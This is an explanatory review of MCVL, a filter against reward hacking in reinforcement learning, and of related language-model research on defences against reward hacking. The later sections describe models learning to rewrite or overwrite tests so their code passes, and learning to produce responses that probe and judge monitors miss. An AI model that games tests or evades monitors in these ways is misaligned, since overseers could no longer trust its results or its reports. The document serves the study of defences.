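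Running ten seeds is enough to reveal a collapse in the average but could miss occasional failures. If a filter succeeds in all ten runs, its real failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Opryshko and colleagues present the main results as learning curves, without a table of final scores or a fixed margin for what counts as "comparable" to the Oracle. They describe the evaluation as a demonstration on diverse hacks rather than a controlled benchmark.

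### Comparison with the Oracle

The base learners hacked, while MCVL's true performance stayed high and finished comparable to the Oracle's in all seven tasks. The filter worked in every case because the copy that trained on a hacking transition learned behaviour that the evaluator scored lower than the alternative. In Rocks and Diamonds, for example, a policy that pushed rocks scored below one that prioritised diamonds.

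The filter's success in Absent Supervisor depended on how the reward model generalized. The supervisor was always present during pretraining, so the reward model was never trained on the punishment cell without one. It still predicted the penalty when the supervisor was absent, and the filter rejected policies that used the cell more often. A different reward model could have fit the seed data perfectly while predicting no penalty in the supervisor's absence, which would have left the filter with no basis for rejecting the hack.

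In Ant, the unfiltered learner did worse than the Oracle on the intended measure. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that seeking high contact forces is a brittle strategy that keeps TD3 from learning a stable gait. The filtered agent learned to walk about as well as the Oracle.

MCVL reached strong performance sooner than the Oracle in Box Moving, Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering. This is surprising because the Oracle trains on the reward used to judge both. Opryshko and colleagues suggest that rejecting transitions that would cause large changes in behaviour lets the agent learn in an easier order. They do not test this idea separately, and the resets after rejections might have helped in a similar way by returning the agent to the start more often.

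Frozen did much worse than MCVL on the robot tasks. A Frozen robot is easy to beat because it has learned only from random movement, but the result is still evidence that the filter is permissive. The MCVL robot also started from random movement and ended up level with the Oracle, so the filter let it learn nearly everything the task requires.

### Direct evidence on permissiveness

The No-Hack version of Box Moving tests permissiveness more directly, and Opryshko and colleagues call it the "crucial control". MC-DDQN rejected no transitions there, not even those with the harmless +5, and learned the optimal policy. The comparison with ordinary DDQN is fair here because the reward has no fault to exploit.

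This result rules out the simplest explanation of MCVL's success in the Full version, which is that MCVL rejects anything new. But the result covers only one small gridworld, where the agent gives up nothing for the new reward.

Opryshko and colleagues did not test any simpler defence in No-Hack, which would have been the best place to show what the forecasts add. An agent would not learn to seek out the +5 if its filter discarded every surprising reward, or if it were trained on a reward model frozen after pretraining. The plotted scale suggests that true performance includes the +5, so both defences should perform worse than MCVL, but this is a prediction.

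In HalfCheetah, the filtered agent's mean ended slightly below the Oracle's, but the difference was within the 95% confidence interval and could be due to chance. Opryshko and colleagues think it was probably because the filter sometimes rejected legitimate transitions or because the resets after detected hacks interrupted useful episodes.

Either explanation would be evidence against the filter's permissiveness. If the resets were the cause, that would also qualify the paper's statement that MCVL does not affect exploration, because each rejection ends an episode early and the agent sees less of what would have come next.

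### Removing or changing parts of the method

Opryshko and colleagues tested changes to individual parts of the method in Box Moving.

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| Check every transition | About the same as checking only surprising rewards, at a higher cost |
| Discard every surprising transition without a forecast | Does not reach the best performance |
| Compare the policy before and after one update | Does not reliably prevent hacking |
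| Keep rejected transitions but give them a large penalty | Less effective than discarding them |
| No pretraining | Hacks like the base learner |
| 100 steps of pretraining | Some seeds avoid hacking |
| 300 steps of pretraining | All seeds avoid hacking |
| Forecasts that are too short | The agent learns the hack more slowly, but still learns it |
| Learned transition model instead of the simulator | Avoids hacking and matches the Oracle |

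The second row is the strongest evidence for forecasting. Discarding by surprise uses the same reward model and threshold as MCVL, but it does not forecast how a transition would change the agent's behaviour. In the Full version, it discarded useful transitions along with the reward-hacking ones. After a short pretraining, the reward model still mispredicts some ordinary rewards, and discarding those transitions keeps it from correcting these errors. MCVL can admit them because learning from them does not harm the forecasted policy.

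The pretraining results are encouraging because most agents had not found the best policy in the Safe version after 300 steps. The evaluator only has to rank the hack below ordinary work, which is easier than doing the work well. However, the agent in Box Moving explores a single corridor, which it can cover many times in 300 steps. A robot with continuous joint angles would need far more seed data for comparable coverage, and Opryshko and colleagues did not vary the amount of seed data for the robots.

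When each forecast used too few updates, the filter rejected only some hacking transitions, so the agent still learned the hack, but more slowly. A designer who watched only the early part of such a run might conclude that the forecasts were long enough.

The learned transition model, trained on random behaviour, worked as well as the simulator. Opryshko and colleagues argue that such a model need not be exact as long as it preserves the ranking of hacking and ordinary behaviour. The argument is reasonable for a corridor where random behaviour reaches the important cells. In Ant or HalfCheetah, random movement almost never produces the speeds at which the fault occurs, so a model trained on it would have to extrapolate to those speeds.

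### Freezing the reward model instead

The most important comparison is with Freeze RM, a baseline that uses no filter. Opryshko and colleagues stop training the reward model after pretraining but let the agent keep learning. Every transition enters the replay buffer, and the agent trains on the rewards that the fixed model predicts instead of those it observes, so a faulty bonus has no direct influence on training.

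Freeze RM freezes only the reward model, whereas the Frozen agent's policy also stops improving. Freeze RM needs no forecasts or scoring rollouts, so it avoids nearly all of MCVL's extra computation.

Freeze RM matched the Oracle's true performance in Box Moving, Rocks and Diamonds, Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah, so the reward model learned from the seed data was already good enough to train on. MCVL's good final performance in these five tasks is therefore not evidence that the filter was necessary.

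In Absent Supervisor, removing the filter greatly reduced performance. Nine of the ten Freeze RM runs ended below the worst Oracle run, while MC-DDQN stayed at the Oracle's level. A paired test comparing the two methods seed by seed gave a probability below 0.0001 that chance alone would produce a difference this large.

This collapse is more accurately described as the agent exploiting errors in its own reward model, which matched neither the intended reward nor the proxy. Opryshko and colleagues call it reward hacking, but it does not meet their own definition because the proxy return also stayed low.

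The collapse also doesn't prove that forecasting made the difference. Freeze RM removes the filter and stops the reward model from learning, and either change could have caused the collapse. MCVL's reward model keeps training on the admitted transitions, so it can correct early mistakes about ordinary states. Freezing the model makes sense in the baseline because without a filter it would learn the faulty reward. But a fairer test of the forecasts would keep training the reward model and discard every surprising transition. Opryshko and colleagues report that variant only for Box Moving, where it did worse than MCVL.

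In Tomato Watering, Freeze RM hacked its reward in the usual sense, with its proxy return rising far above any achievable true return while its true performance fell. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. MCVL scores its forecasts with a world model whose predictions the bucket cannot distort, while Freeze RM has no forecasts to score and so doesn't use that model. The result therefore cannot separate the benefit of the filter from the benefit of the model.

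The robot tasks show smaller differences. In Ant, the Freeze RM agents collected about 2.7 times as much proxy reward as the filtered ones, and their reward model's predictions followed the inflated proxy rather than true performance. True performance collapsed in only one of the ten runs, so the average hardly changed. The table gives the number of runs, out of ten, that ended with lower true performance than the worst Oracle run.

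| Task | Freeze RM | MCVL |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 9 | Not reported |
| Ant | 3 | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 1 |

The robot figures are weak evidence for Opryshko and colleagues' conclusion that Freeze RM is somewhat more prone to failure. If a method were as good as the Oracle, the two lowest of the twenty runs would both belong to it 24% of the time, and the three lowest would all belong to it 11% of the time. Counts of one, two and three are therefore all compatible with no difference between the methods.

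The researchers expect the filter to matter more where a small seed dataset cannot capture the intended reward. This is plausible, but the filter scores its forecasts with the same reward model. If the model is accurate enough, the agent can train on it directly without the filter, and if it is too inaccurate, it will also give the hack the wrong score. The filter is most useful between these extremes, where the model ranks whole policies correctly but has errors that an agent could exploit by training on it. Absent Supervisor seems to be such a case, but the experiments give little indication of how common these cases are.

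### Help that a real designer might not have

Each of the four gridworlds needed a Safe version for pretraining. To build one for Tomato Watering or Rocks and Diamonds, a designer has to know about the bucket or the switch and remove it. A designer who knows that much could often fix the reward or the environment instead, which would make the filter unnecessary.

A designer may sometimes have a trusted setting without knowing what will go wrong elsewhere. One example is a laboratory under constant supervision, which the Absent Supervisor environment reproduces closely. Seed data from such a setting would be useful even if nobody had anticipated the particular hack. The designer would still have to be confident that no hack was possible there, because the evaluator learns to value whatever reward the seed data contains.

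The robot experiments needed no Safe version, but only because Opryshko and colleagues designed faults that random movement was unlikely to trigger. They report that undirected exploration finds the hacks quickly in the gridworlds. A designer facing an unknown fault can't tell in advance whether random exploration is likely to trigger it.

The filter also had access to the true dynamics in every experiment except the one with a learned model, so it could simulate both forecasted policies for as long as necessary, with no error in where they ended up. This is realistic for some uses, since many robots train in simulators. It is less realistic for an agent that learns from people or in a changing environment, where no simulator can show what a new policy would lead to.

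MCVL received the most help in Tomato Watering, where it stopped the hack only when Opryshko and colleagues supplied a transition model that tracks which tomatoes really have water. They compare the agent to a person in virtual reality who still knows where they physically are. But the intended reward depends on which tomatoes really have water, so anyone with such a model could calculate that reward and train the agent on it. The experiment shows that the filter can use undistorted information, but it doesn't show that the filter can detect a distortion by itself.

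The filter also had a less visible advantage, because it was developed alongside its tests. Opryshko and colleagues changed the filter after seeing it let hacks through in preliminary runs, and one of those failures occurred in Rocks and Diamonds, which is also among the final tests. They set the forecast length, number of rollouts and threshold separately for several tasks, although they report no extensive tuning for the robot tasks and used one set of values there with few exceptions. Results on tasks that weren't used to design the filter would be stronger evidence.

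### When the environment changes

Two further experiments in Absent Supervisor show how sensitive the filter is to differences between pretraining and later training. In the first, Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors from one to ten. This changed only what the agent observed, not the layout or the rewards, but the filter became less consistent at detecting the hack.

The cause was the reward model. The networks had trouble with the unfamiliar observations, and the predicted rewards moved far from the correct ones. This weakness is the one described in the theory, and a surprisingly small change exposed it. Moving a camera or changing the lighting could have a comparable effect on a real robot.

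In the second experiment, removing two walls after pretraining opened a new route to the goal that avoided the punishment cell. This route was shorter than the old safe one, though crossing the cell was still faster. MC-DDQN learned the new safe route, which is some evidence that it allows legitimate improvements that were not available during pretraining. But it also rejected hacking transitions less reliably than before.

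Both results, like the No-Hack and Freeze RM experiments, come from supplementary material that may not have been peer reviewed. Both are from the same small gridworld, so they cannot show how quickly detection would deteriorate in other environments. But they suggest that a designer who pretrains in one setting and deploys in another should expect the filter to be weakest when conditions have changed.

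### Faults that are present from the start

In all seven tasks, the evaluator learns to judge behavior before the agent has much chance to exploit the fault. The filter doesn't have this advantage when the ordinary reward is already wrong, as Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge is the case in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They recommend combining MCVL with better reward design, such as reward shaping that adds guidance without changing which policy is best.

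The same limit applies to several of the hacks that Laidlaw and colleagues used to test their penalties. In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed throughout training, so an evaluator trained on ordinary driving would learn to score by average speed. If it correctly predicted the effect of blocking on-ramps, it would score a policy that blocks them higher than one that doesn't, and the filter would admit the experience that teaches the hack. An occupancy penalty can still discourage that policy, because human drivers rarely stop on a ramp permanently.

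We therefore can't conclude from the two sets of experiments which defence is better in general. The MCVL tests used faults that appear after the agent has learned a reasonable objective, while most tests of occupancy penalties used proxies that were flawed from the start. Opryshko and colleagues did not train an agent with ORPO on their tasks, and only checked, in the gridworlds, whether a suitable coefficient existed. Nobody has published results for MCVL in the traffic, pandemic or glucose simulators.

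### Running time

Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with MCVL. Opryshko and colleagues report average times per run on one eighth of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. The last column is a rough estimate of how many checks each run made, assuming that one forecast update takes as long as one ordinary training step and that the rollouts take no time.

| Task | Training steps | Without the filter | With the filter | Slowdown | Estimated checks |
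|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 200,000 | 75 minutes | 135 minutes | 1.8 | 8 |
| Ant | 1,000,000 | 68 minutes | 206 minutes | 3.0 | 100 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000,000 | 65 minutes | 272 minutes | 4.2 | 160 |

In HalfCheetah, for instance, the filter added 207 minutes, enough time for about 3.2 million ordinary steps. Each check takes 20,000 updates, so the filter probably ran about 160 checks. The true number could be several times higher or lower, but even if it were ten times higher, fewer than 1% of steps would have led to a check.

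The slowdown is therefore modest only because surprising rewards were rare. Because they were rare, almost all of the robots' experience also entered the buffer without a forecast. The threshold thus contributed at least as much to the robots' success in learning to move as the rule that compares the two copies. HalfCheetah apparently triggered the most checks, which fits the suspicion that the filter rejected some legitimate experience there.

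Opryshko and colleagues do not report comparable slowdowns for the gridworlds. Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering each took 12 to 14 hours on a desktop graphics processor for ten seeds, Rocks and Diamonds a day, and Box Moving two hours. The relative overhead was probably much larger than for the robots, because the training runs are short compared with a single check. The researchers expect that storing intermediate results and running rollouts in batches would reduce the overhead.

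### Independent checks

Opryshko and colleagues published the work in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* for a conference in August 2026 and released their code. As of early October 2026, there appear to be no public reviews or independent replications, so all the results for MCVL come from the group that designed it. As a first test, another group could use the No-Hack version to compare MCVL, Freeze RM and the rule that discards every surprising transition. This would be quick, since an experiment in Box Moving takes about two hours.

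## Filtering reward hacks in language-model training

MCVL has only been tested on gridworlds and simulated robots. Developers of language models also discard suspicious training samples, but most of their filters check whether a sample is itself a hack, while MCVL checks whether learning from the sample would lower a chosen objective.

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose a model solves a programming problem correctly and also overwrites the function that tests its solution. The response isn't a hack, because the solution works, but training on it may teach the model to overwrite tests.

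### Hacks in the training examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can identify exactly which responses are hacks. The model must use arithmetic to reach a target from a few numbers, using each number once, such as 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The problem is in one file and the test in another, and the model returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and the intended reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem. The model can hack by changing the target or by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

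Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to hack when Khalifa and colleagues trained it directly with reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned the original model on about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Following common practice, they had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. The fine-tuned model still almost never hacked, but reinforcement learning then raised its hacking rate to 96%. Filtering by proxy reward could not have prevented this, since a successful hack earns the proxy reward.

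The researchers tried several defences on this model, including inoculation prompting. In this method, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts, describing the loophole and inviting the model to use it. The developer keeps hacked samples in the training data and removes the instruction after training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the aim is to make the model associate hacking with the unusual prompt instead of with ordinary use.

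| Defence | Hacking rate | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% in the final evaluation | Falls as hacking spreads |
| Mild instruction not to tamper | Below 20% | About 0.40 |
| Strict instruction not to tamper | Below 20% | Falls to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Near 100% with the instruction, almost none without it | Falls early, then partly recovers |
| Penalty for detected hacks | Below 20%, with larger penalties working better | Recovers and keeps improving |
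| Removing hacks from the fine-tuning data | Near zero | About 0.78, the highest |

Removing the hacked examples worked best, but it requires an exact check of every example's intended reward, done only once, before training. The penalty requires a detector throughout training, although in this task simply comparing the files reveals any tampering.

A detected hack still receives a reward of $1-p$, where $p$ is the penalty, while the expected reward of an honest attempt is the model's chance of solving the problem. An honest attempt therefore has a higher expected reward only if the model succeeds more than 75% of the time with a penalty of 0.25, or more than 25% of the time with a penalty of 0.75. If the model cannot solve the problem, hacking has the higher reward at either penalty.

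Clean examples also don't protect a model that finds the loophole by itself. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models without any fine-tuning examples, and two of them learned to hack during reinforcement learning. A filter for fine-tuning data would have had nothing to remove in those runs.

### Detectors that make mistakes

Most tasks have no exact test for a hack. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda, studies imperfect detectors by training Qwen3-4B in two environments. In one, the model can overwrite the tests for its code, and in the other, a medical conversation, it earns partial reward for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. Models trained with the best interventions performed as well as models trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking.

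Early runs in the coding environment show the difference between the two questions. The researchers used an exact detector to drop every hacked response, but hacking still slowly rose to 0.9%. The training data still included correct responses that also tried to overwrite the tests, and these attempts became more common. Inoculation prompting gave only partial protection in this environment, and its results varied widely between runs.

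A follow-up by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, is less encouraging. It runs each setting with ten random seeds and adds an environment in which the model can earn reward by inventing facts for a biography. In the coding environment, the researchers penalised responses flagged by either of two realistic detectors: a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) or a second language model acting as a judge. Most runs still ended in hacking, and the trained models solved about as many problems as before training.

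The type of error mattered more than the number of errors. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by flipping correct labels at random. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real detectors that were equally or more accurate before training. The model learned to produce the particular kinds of response that real detectors miss, but random errors have no pattern for it to learn.

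Even if a detector's errors are random, enough of them can make hacking earn more reward than honest attempts. In the coding environment, a correct solution earns 3, code that compiles earns another 0.5, and the standard penalty for a flagged solution is 3. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8, while an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. At 70% accuracy, the hack averages 1.4 and the honest attempt averages 0.65.

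A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will work. Several judges performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it. Models trained with the strongest judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained with the standard judge. Adding a second judge may help less than hoped. In three runs where the standard judge lost 43 percentage points of accuracy, judges the model had never trained against lost 30 to 34 points on the same responses.

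Dropping flagged responses instead of penalising them stopped the model from shifting its internal representations to evade the probe. But hacks that the probe could never recognise still got through, and dropping responses brought no benefit with the judge. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more but also increased the incentive to evade the detector.

Hacking in the medical environment fell by 23 percentage points with a more sensitive threshold, easier problems and a stronger judge. This brought it down to the level of a model trained without the loophole, without reducing performance. In the biography environment, the same changes eliminated hacking when a judge was used, but reduced it by only 9 points when a probe was used. Wong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no method fully stopped hacking without affecting performance. The medical result seems to be an exception, but the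 designers already knew what hack to look for.

### A learned hacking score

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the trained model to learn what to filter. It compares the model's responses with those of the model before RLHF and infers a reward function that would explain the change. It then splits this reward into many small features and looks for those whose contribution to the reward of known hacks is unusually large. A response's hacking score is the total contribution of these features.

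In the filtering version of the method, the model writes several responses to each prompt. The method subtracts a penalty based on each response's hacking score, then picks the response that rates highest. It discards that response if its hacking score is still too high, and fine-tunes the model on the selected responses that remain. In one test, this reduced the share of harmless requests the model refused from 23.4% to 11.5%, while its refusals of harmful requests stayed at about 90%. Training against the hacking score with reinforcement learning reduced refusals of harmless requests further, to 8.2%, but took about twice as much compute.

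The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack, so it may miss hacks nobody anticipated, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. It also works only after RLHF has finished, when the model has already learned the hack.

### Estimating what a sample would teach

Research on data attribution comes closer to MCVL's question. It estimates how much each training sample contributes to a chosen target, such as performance on a validation set. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $f(\theta)$ a target that should be high, and $\ell(\theta,z)$ the training loss on sample $z$. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the target by approximately

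$$f(\theta-\eta\nabla\ell(\theta,z)) - f(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla f(\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta,z).$$

This first-order estimate is the dot product of two gradients. It is positive if training on the sample moves the parameters in a direction that raises the target. Suppose a model has two parameters, the target's gradient is (2, 1), and the sample moves the parameters in the direction (1, −3). The dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −1, so a filter would drop the sample.

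In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply this estimate to PPO. Their target rises when the policy becomes more likely to take actions that turned out better than average. By removing the records with the most negative estimates, they matched ordinary PPO in 20% to 67% fewer rounds of training. When they trained a language model to be less toxic, the filter dropped about half the data and cut total running time to roughly a quarter.

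However, this filter uses the proxy reward to determine which actions are better than average. A successful hack would score very well on that reward, so the filter would probably keep it. Hu and colleagues designed the filter to remove misleading learning signals and did not test it on reward hacking.

Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, use a target that doesn't depend on the proxy. They collect worked solutions that people prefer and drop any response whose gradient step they estimate would make those solutions less likely. They give more weight to the remaining responses with the highest estimates. Across five models, this raised exact-match accuracy on GSM8K by 5.7 to 12.6 percentage points over PPO.

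Much like MCVL's evaluator, the preferred solutions let the filter reject a response with a high reward. Shu and colleagues wanted to remove correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, a problem related to reward hacking. But they did not measure hacking in a task with a known loophole, and some of the gain may come from the extra information in the preferred solutions.

The estimates are also rough. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) retrained simulated robots without selected groups of samples and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. Over two rounds of training, the rank correlation for the simple gradient product was only 0.06 in Ant and 0.14 in HalfCheetah, where 1 is a perfect ranking. An estimate that follows a sample's effect through later updates reached 0.19 and 0.22. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, some samples that looked harmful within one round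 proved helpful over several.

### Gradient products and full forecasts

A gradient product needs one gradient for the target and one for each sample, while a single MCVL check in a gridworld can take 10,000 learner updates. The gradient product needs less computation because it assumes that the effect of one small step indicates the effect of further learning. This assumption can fail. Suppose that moving the parameters a distance $x$ in the direction given by training on a sample changes the target by $x - 2x^2$. A step of 0.01 raises the target slightly, so the sample passes the gradient-product check. If learning continues in that direction until $x$ = 1, the target falls by 1. A full forecast could detect this loss if it ran long enough.

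MCVL runs the forecasted policies and scores the states they reach, including states the agent has never visited, whereas the gradient filters evaluate their target on a fixed set of data. If a hack affects only prompts unlike those in the set, the product may be close to zero, and the filter may not detect the hack.

Gradient products might give earlier warning of reward hacks than short forecasts, because they also reflect small changes in probability. Single-update forecasts missed hacks that had not yet changed the agent's behaviour. No published experiment appears to have compared the two methods on a reward hack.

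### Obstacles to using MCVL on language models

No published experiment appears to have applied MCVL to a language model either, so we can only infer how well it would work there. The most obvious obstacle is the extra computation. Wong and colleagues train on 256 responses per step. If a forecast took only ten steps, checking every response separately with two copies would add 256 × 2 × 10 = 5,120 training steps to each ordinary one. Checking 1% of responses would still add about 51.

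MCVL keeps the number of checks low by skipping rewards that its reward model predicts well. Keeping that number low is harder when the reward is 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing. If the reward model predicted 0.35 for every response because the learner solves 35% of problems, it would be wrong by 0.35 or 0.65 every time, and every response would trigger a check. A reward model that read the response could do better, but it would have to judge whether the solution was correct. Gradient products might provide a trigger that takes less compute, with full forecasts run only for the samples they flag.

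Common training methods for language models also lack the replay buffer that MCVL protects. PPO and GRPO are on-policy, so they train on fresh responses from the current model and then discard them. Training on a hacked response can still make the model more likely to produce similar responses in the next round. A realistic forecast would have to generate those new responses too, which would take even more compute.

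GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so removing one response can change the updates from the others. Suppose one of 16 responses passes by hacking and the other 15 fail. Removing the hack leaves 15 equal rewards, so the group provides no learning signal. If some of the others had passed without hacking, removing the hack would change the size of their updates. The filter would therefore have to compare whole groups with and without the suspicious response.

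The designer can check fine-tuning data in advance because it is a fixed collection, but MCVL may have to forecast past fine-tuning into reinforcement learning to reveal the harm from hacked examples. In *Countdown-Code*, the fine-tuned model hardly hacked until reinforcement learning began, and hacking then emerged within about 100 steps. A forecast that stopped after fine-tuning would probably have found little difference between training with the hacked examples and training without them.

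The hardest problem is finding an evaluator that cannot be fooled by reward hacks. In RLHF, the reward model is already the proxy, so a frozen copy of it would make the same mistakes. An independent judge might be better, but experiments by Wong and colleagues suggest that different judges share weaknesses. Their results for dropping flagged responses are the closest evidence available for MCVL, which also discards data instead of penalising it. In those experiments, hacks that the detector could not recognise still got through.

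MCVL might still need fewer trusted labels than a detector that judges every training response. A designer with exact checks for a few hundred held-out tasks could have both forecasted models attempt them and compare the scores. The model would never train on these tasks, so it would have less opportunity to learn the weaknesses of the checks. But the tasks would have to contain the same loophole, or the two models might score equally well and the tie would let the hack through.
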